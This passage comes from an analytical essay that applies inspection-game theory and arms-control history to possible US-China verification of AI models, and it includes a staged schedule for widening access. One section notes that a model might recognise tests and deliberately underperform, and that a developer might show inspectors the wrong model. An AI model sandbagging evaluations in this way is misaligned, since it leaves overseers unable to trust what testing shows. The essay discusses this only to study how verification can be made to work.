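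Von Stengel also found that the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the rival plans or has already committed without being caught, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to the gain from it. So Washington could plan its inspections without knowing whether Beijing had already cheated.

### Announcing the odds

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can do better by announcing its strategy in advance. He also dropped the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain, since an inspector that wants the agreement to work loses when it catches a violation, though it loses more when it misses one.

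Publicly committing to the odds of an inspection can halve the inspector's expected loss. Suppose that a caught violation in the two-period game gives the inspector a payoff of −0.5 instead of 1, while the other payoffs stay the same. If both sides choose in secret, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, the rival cheats in that period with probability 2/3, and the inspector expects to lose 2/3. Now suppose the inspector announces that a public draw with the same odds will decide when it inspects. The rival gains nothing by cheating while the inspection remains, so it complies, and the inspector can raise the odds very slightly to make sure. The rival cheats only if the draw uses up the inspection in the first period, so the inspector's expected loss falls to 1/3.

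The rival can't make a similar announcement, because it would have to say publicly that it might break its promise. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, likewise say it is reasonable in arms control to assume that only the inspector can announce its strategy.

The announcement works only if the inspector can't change its mind. Once the rival complies, the inspector would rather save its inspection, so both sides need to see that the draw is binding. Two governments could run the draw with the sealed numbers described earlier for test results. Each would choose a random number and send the other a fingerprint of it, then both would reveal their numbers and use the sum to decide whether to inspect. Neither could control the result alone. A government that refused to reveal its number would have to accept an inspection.

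Even with a draw, the rival can cheat freely after the last inspection. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency instead of a fixed number. If there were a 60 per cent chance of an inspection each month, for example, the rival would never know that the inspectors had finished for the year. But the inspected side would no longer know how many inspections to expect. There would be about seven a year on average, and usually between four and ten. A state worried about leaks might insist on a cap, and the rival could then cheat safely once the inspectors had reached it.

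### When checking reveals too much

In these games, a leak lowers the inspected state's payoff. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that a leak can also destroy the agreement by changing what the inspecting state wants to do.

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and they should often prefer such an agreement. They argue that letting inspectors look wherever they liked would remove the fear of secret cheating, but the inspectors would also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race.

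Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects cheating. It has to be high enough to deter the first state from arming secretly. It also has to be low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. A deal is possible only if

τ(min) ≤ τ(max),

where τ(min) is the lowest level that deters cheating and τ(max) is the highest level that is safe for the monitored state. If monitoring revealed nothing except whether the state was arming, some deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. An appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the model to two states that can both arm and reaches similar results.

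They test the theory on three periods, starting with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and inspecting either the office or the palaces could show it how to get past his guards. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

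Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check on it without the builder's help. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspectors, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Britain resisted such inspections partly because it feared they would reveal its dangerously low stocks of war material, and that France would then stop believing British promises of protection.

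In the third period, the Cold War, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time. They made this proposal in the early 1980s, but officials in Washington later concluded that they couldn't accept the same inspections at home. Narrower inspections made the INF Treaty possible. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their armed forces resisted inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

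Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when a weapon is small, quick to produce and hard to tell apart from civilian goods. They say warships should be easier to limit without the other side's cooperation than cyber weapons of similar importance. An AI model is an extreme case, because a company can copy it in minutes and use the same file for customer service and network attacks. The weights that could show whether a model is dangerous are also what a rival would most like to steal. That suggests the minimum access needed to verify compliance is high and the maximum a state can safely concede is low, with little or no room between them.

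There is probably more room to concede access to Chinese open-weight models, which the United States can already test on its own, much as Britain could watch a foreign shipyard.

### Other explanations for failed agreements

Coe and Vaynman's evidence is broad but doesn't show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. They calculate that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases they chose, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They conclude more cautiously that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of failed agreements.

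Their account of Iraq also depends on a doubtful comparison. Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped seeking banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that American-led investigators established this at modest cost after the invasion. But those investigators worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Inspectors checking that a developer has no undisclosed model would also have to prove a negative, but with the developer and its government still in charge.

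States may also want more from arms control than lower costs. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer argues that governments pursue disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once, and he finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. If he is right, a leading state might reject a safe and verifiable deal because it expects to win the race without one. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. But the rival would then have to sign an agreement that left it behind.

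Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks we first need to explain why adversaries decide to negotiate at all. This seems a fair point about the United States and China. They have not publicly reached the stage of rejecting each other's inspection terms, so the trade-off can't yet be the main reason they have no inspection agreement, though both may have anticipated it.

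### How well the model fits AI

The least reliable number in the worked case is the chance of detection. The inspecting state could estimate it by having its own engineers build 20 models with a hidden skill at network attacks and counting how many its inspectors find. If they found ten, the best estimate would be 0.5, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.27 to 0.73. At 0.73, grey-box inspections in about four periods out of ten would be enough to deter. At 0.27, even inspecting in every period would fall just short of the 0.3 threshold. A rival's engineers might also hide the skill better than the inspectors' colleagues did.

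Strictly speaking, deterrence depends on the detection rate the rival expects. A state could deter cheating with poor inspectors if the rival thought they were good, so the state has another reason to keep its methods secret.

#### Models that hold back

The worked case allowed only one black-box inspection per period. If inspectors could run two, and each had an independent 0.2 chance of detecting a violation, the combined chance would be

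1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

That is above the threshold, so repeated black-box tests would deter after all, and they leak much less than the alternatives.

The two chances are unlikely to be independent. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms will probably do so both times. If four violations in five were invisible to black-box testing for this reason, more tests would never raise the chance of detection above 0.2. The developer might also show the inspectors the wrong model each time. Dresher warned of a similar problem, that the inspected side might tamper with whatever the inspector samples from.

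White-box access is most valuable here, but it doesn't help if inspectors never see the right model. If the rival cheated in an exempt military laboratory, the 0.9 in the table would become zero.

#### False alarms

Inspectors may also accuse an honest state. An imitation network might contain an accidental weakness that lets a harmless model through, or the two sides might disagree about whether an attack was really "unaided". Let *f* be the chance that an inspection wrongly finds a violation and brings the full penalty. Honesty then has an expected cost of *q* × *f* × *b*, and inspections deter only if

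*q* ≥ *g* / (*p*(*d*) × (*g* + *b*) − *f* × *b*).

If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, the probability of a grey-box inspection has to rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The honest state then expects to lose 1.4 from leaks and 0.5 from undeserved penalties, which together exceed the 1.5 at which it values the deal, so it would reject it. With these numbers, it would accept only if the false-alarm rate were below about 5 per cent.

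Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model but say that a modest rate wouldn't change their results, while a higher one would make a deal harder to sustain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes false alarms and assumes that the inspector announces its procedures in advance. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected state still complies. Two governments could apply this to AI by agreeing beforehand how many successes count as a violation and requiring a second test before any penalty. The second test would reduce false alarms but cause another leak.

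#### Losses that can't be reversed

An average leak cost of 6 per white-box inspection could describe two very different situations. The inspectors might learn something modest every time, or they might learn nothing 98 times out of 100 and leave with the weights the other two times. In the second situation, each theft would cost 300, as much as the deal is worth in 200 periods. With four inspections a year, the chance of at least one theft within five years would be

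1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

A government might accept the first situation and refuse the second even though the average loss is the same. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, so a state could reduce the possible loss by offering white-box access only to older models. But inspectors would learn less about the models they worry about most.

The inspected state could also threaten to punish theft, which creates a second inspection game with the roles reversed. Suppose the weights are worth 50 to the inspecting side, and getting caught would cost it 7. By the same formula as before, the inspected state would have to catch at least

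50 / (50 + 7) ≈ 88 per cent

of attempts to deter them. It would be safer to let inspectors work only on machines from which they can't copy the weights.

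## Could rivals widen access step by step?

Rivals could probably widen access gradually as far as tests of released models, because those steps leak little and either side can stop. Going deeper would be much harder, because a state that wanted to steal a model could behave well in the early steps and wait until it had enough access to do so.

### Three theories of gradual exchange

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed reversing the arms race by a method he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a conciliatory step, invites the other to respond, and carries out the step without waiting for a deal. Under his rules, as quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the risk of each step should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated, so the first should be small. The steps should come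 in several fields and continue for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't respond at once. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a critique from 1965, adds that no step should be so large that the other side can't reciprocate. By that standard, publishing the weights of America's best model would be a bad start, because China has nothing comparable to open in return.

In 1963 President Kennedy stopped American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of Kennedy's announcement negotiators had agreed on a hotline. The exchange had stalled by autumn because West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and the Soviets had begun to offer initiatives of their own, which Washington had to match or damage the improved relations. Kennedy's national security adviser said he hadn't heard of GRIT,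 Osgood's plan, until many years later, so the episode resembles the plan but is a weak test of it. Neither side gave up anything that limited its future options.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd sets a stricter condition for the first step. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he finds that a costly gesture can convince a rival that a state is trustworthy if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the theory further in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

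A simplified version shows how large the gesture has to be. Suppose it costs *c*, and the rival responds cooperatively with probability *t*. An honest state then gains *H* from lasting cooperation, while a state that plans to exploit the rival gains *E*. Only the honest state makes the gesture if

*t* × *E* < *c* < *t* × *H*.

If *t* is 0.5, *H* is 10 and *E* is 6, the state making the gesture has to lose between 3 and 5 by it. A black-box test that loses the inspected side only 0.5 is no evidence of its intentions, because a dishonest state would allow it too. If *E* is as large as *H*, no gesture works. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, though people in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

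*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners, each unsure whether the other will betray them. They set the stakes together, and each decides whether to cooperate. In the outcome Watson examines, they start with small stakes and learn about each other over time.

How fast the stakes rise matters as much as where they start. A partner that plans to betray can take a gain of *s* now or wait for a larger gain *s*′ in the next round. If it discounts later gains by a factor δ, and the partnership survives until then with probability *p*, it does better to wait when

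δ × *p* × *s*′ > *s*.

With δ at 0.9 and *p* at 0.8, it waits whenever the stakes are due to grow by more than about 39 per cent. In the previous section's example, a white-box inspection had three times the leak cost of a grey-box one. With a jump that large, the inspected side could infer very little about what the inspectors would do next from their good behaviour during grey-box tests.

Widening access step by step is more likely to work if the partners can commit to a plan. Watson's companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that trustworthy partners can then be told apart from untrustworthy ones quickly, and that trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. But rival governments find it hard to commit. They may also fail to notice a betrayal, because the theft of a training method might never be discovered. The inspected side could plant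 harmless, distinctive details in what it shows and look for them in the rival's later models, but this would probably catch only careless thieves.

Osgood and Watson recommend a small first step, while Kydd's theory implies that a very small one would not reassure the other side. Both can be right if the early steps serve mainly to set up procedures and find faults in them. The two sides would then learn about each other's intentions only when a step required a substantial sacrifice.

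### What the published proposals would do first

So far, Washington and Beijing have promised an incident channel and are expected to exchange testing practices. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the renewed dialogue to begin by building a common understanding rather than negotiating specific outcomes. The 2024 talks in Geneva show why that might help. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to end export controls. The commentary also argues that Washington should refuse to trade any chips for safety commitments.

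Karson and Koh, researchers at the American think tank IAPS, describe the first step in most detail. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, limited to technical facts about incidents. The two sides would also use it for routine messages so that it works in a crisis. They worry it might not, because Beijing didn't answer hotline calls after an American bomb hit its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, and the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They would let the channel grow "as conditions allow" but don't define the conditions.

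Lee and Hedlin, in their Project Syndicate commentary of October 2026, would start with domestic reforms. They want the United States to publish its testing framework and make it binding, and to have an industry body or government agency choose and pay the companies' auditors. China would need to connect the internet regulator's authority with the skills of its technical bodies. Karson and Koh agree that both countries have weak reporting systems but would open the channel anyway, because building those systems first may take too long. Their argument seems right for incident notices, which do little harm even when they are incomplete. It is less convincing for model tests, because each government first needs to be able to run them at home.

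The longest sequence comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans before the world is ready. An appendix sets out six stages, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification.
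2. They open secure channels, announce major training runs in advance, and make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential systems, leaving out weights and algorithms.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with a joint technical body that can test models.
5. The parties work on the problems that they must solve before anyone can safely build superintelligence.
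6. They put the solutions into practice.

The appendix gives no dates and no rule for deciding when a stage is complete. It also moves from disclosures that exclude weights to a joint body that tests models, with no stage in which the two states examine each other's models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, notes that researchers have yet to examine many questions of implementation in any detail, so the lack of dates and a completion rule is not surprising.

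### An illustrative schedule

The table below is an illustration that combines the proposed early steps with the kinds of access described earlier. Neither government has publicly proposed this combination.

| Step | Condition for advancing | Ground for stopping | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notices | Both sides have answered routine messages for six months | One side knew of a serious cross-border incident and hid it | Details of the incident and the weakness behind it |
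| 2. Shared test methods | Both sides' testers get nearly the same score on one open-weight model | A developer trains its models on the shared tests | Knowledge of which attacks each side tests for |
| 3. Each side tests its own model on common questions | Sealed results match a later check on the released model | A mismatch that the developer can't explain | The score, and with it part of the gap |
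| 4. Black-box tests of released models | Inspectors keep to their query budget, and their results fit those from step 3 | Evidence that developers trained on the inspectors' transcripts | Model outputs and any jailbreaks |
| 5. Grey-box tests with safeguards removed | Inspectors find most of the dangerous skills planted in trial models, and neither side finds a leak | Somebody exploits a reported weakness before the developer repairs it | Reasoning traces and flaws in the safeguards |
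| 6. White-box tests at a guarded or neutral site | No further step; tests continue only while shallower ones leave the question open | Any attempt to copy the weights | Technique, and the whole model if a copy gets out |

The losses in the last column are small for the first four steps and large for the last two.

The two sides could rehearse the sixth step long before they reach it by putting an open-weight model in the guarded site and hiring a team to try to smuggle the weights out. If the team succeeded, no secret would be lost because the weights are already public, and the engineers could fix the site before a closed model arrived.

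### Where the schedule could fail

The leader has a reason to stop after step 4. By then it has some assurance about the rival's models, and grey-box access is the first step that requires it to give up much. If Beijing expects this, it won't accept losses in the early steps in the hope of deeper access later. Each step therefore has to be worth taking even if no other follows. Incident notices are worth it on their own, but step 3 may not be. A trailing state would reveal part of the gap and get in return a score it can't yet check, so it might insist on taking steps 3 and 4 together.

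The trailing state could also leave after getting the early benefits, such as advance warning of attacks. The draft treaty discourages this by requiring 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its advanced chips or make them unusable. No government would accept that condition for leaving an exchange of model tests. A milder rule would require the departing state to keep accepting inspections until both sides had carried out the same number. It could still refuse, but the other side would then have lost only one round of inspections.

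The schedule's slow pace is a more serious problem. At six months a step, it takes three years, while Moonshot released a successor to Kimi K3 after about three months. Christian Ruhl, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, warns that measures focused on current capabilities stay relevant for a few months at most. The schedule should therefore refer to each side's most capable released model rather than a named model, and the two sides should update the tests before every step. Even then, if a model became good enough at AI research to suggest useful training methods on request, black-box access would no longer be a low-risk step.

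A change of government could also end the process. If the first step began in January 2027, grey-box testing would be due in January 2029, just as a new American president took office. That president would have to make the largest concessions in a deal that a predecessor had agreed to. A treaty would bind a successor more firmly than an understanding between leaders, but it would need the support of two thirds of the Senate.

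A single suspected leak might end the process sooner. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) found in a survey experiment that Americans readily treat another state's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubt its conciliatory ones. Mobilising a small part of an army convinced them more than withdrawing a large part. Washington and Beijing already disagree about leaks. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to collect the outputs of American models, and that China called the accusation groundless. If a similar dispute arose during step 4, Washington would have a reason to stop, but Beijing would deny it. The schedule would need evidence that both sides accept, such as a sealed log of every answer the inspectors received.

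### Smaller, simultaneous and unequal steps

Dividing a step into smaller ones limits what a state can lose before it notices a betrayal. Twenty days of grey-box testing could become four sessions of five days, with a pause after each to look for leaks. Shorter sessions don't protect the weights, because a thief needs only one session to copy them. But the two sides could start with old models, where less is at risk, and gradually move to newer ones.

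Suppose the weights lose half their value to a thief every six months, so a two-year-old model's weights are worth a sixteenth as much as a new model's. If each white-box session used a model two months younger than the last, the stakes would rise by about 26 per cent each session. Using the invented numbers above, that is less than the 39 per cent rise at which a thief would start to wait. But reaching a new model would take 12 such increases, or three years with one session a quarter.

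In a simultaneous exchange, both sides open their models at the same time, and each can stop if the other does. Neither has to go first, which removes the main risk in Osgood's method. But the exchange doesn't make the two models equally valuable, and a state that quickly learns what it wanted can still leave early.

Unequal steps deal with the difference in value, but Beijing would dislike signing an agreement that gave it weaker rights. GRIT avoids this because each side announces its own step and neither signs anything. For example, China might open Qwen4-Max to grey-box tests while the United States allowed black-box tests of a released model. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, argues that such reciprocal steps could allow for asymmetric arms control. She also cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the method ensures good behaviour as the stakes rise, while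 the temptation to exploit the other side grows with each round.

Unequal steps also encourage haggling. Karson and Koh expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions just for taking part. Their safeguard is that both governments should see roughly equal risk in having no channel at all. That may be true for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it is much less likely for deep access, because the leading state has more to lose from granting it.

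### Neutral hosts and joint bodies

A third party could hold the weights and run the inspectors' tests, so that neither side saw the other's secrets. Under the draft treaty, the joint technical body would do this, testing models at its own facilities or at monitored data centres. Member states might learn which tests it ran and get a summary of the results, but they could not access models they hadn't trained unless the owner agreed. This would considerably reduce the risk from leaks.

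The draft also lets the body share detailed information with member states, or with the public, if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, and the owner cannot veto the decision. Whether a developer's secrets stayed secret would therefore depend on one official's judgment, and both governments would fight over who got the job. They would also have to trust the staff, some of whom would probably come from the rival state or report to its intelligence services.

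A neutral country would have similar problems. Its site would hold models from both sides, so one successful break-in could expose both, and every other intelligence service would have a reason to attempt it. The host might want to examine the models itself, and either side could pressure it. However, a neutral host could also discourage withdrawal. The draft suggests that states could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if a party withdrew. This would work only if both sides trusted the host not to abuse that power.

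Some of this distrust concerns machines, and the two sides can do more to reduce that part. They could buy ten identical servers, pick one at random to use, and take the other nine apart. If one side had tampered with a single server, there would be a nine-in-ten chance of that server being taken apart. The method fails if the engineers can't recognise the tampering, which might happen if the change is inside a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues more generally that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready, so guards and locked rooms may matter more at first than sealed chips.

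The location also determines which risk remains. If the inspection takes place at a guarded site in the owner's country, the weights never cross a border, but the owner has more opportunities to show the wrong model. A neutral site lets the inspectors control the machines more closely but requires the owner to send its weights abroad. The United States would probably insist on keeping American weights at home, where China would have more reason to fear a staged test, so the two countries might need different kinds of site for the same inspection.
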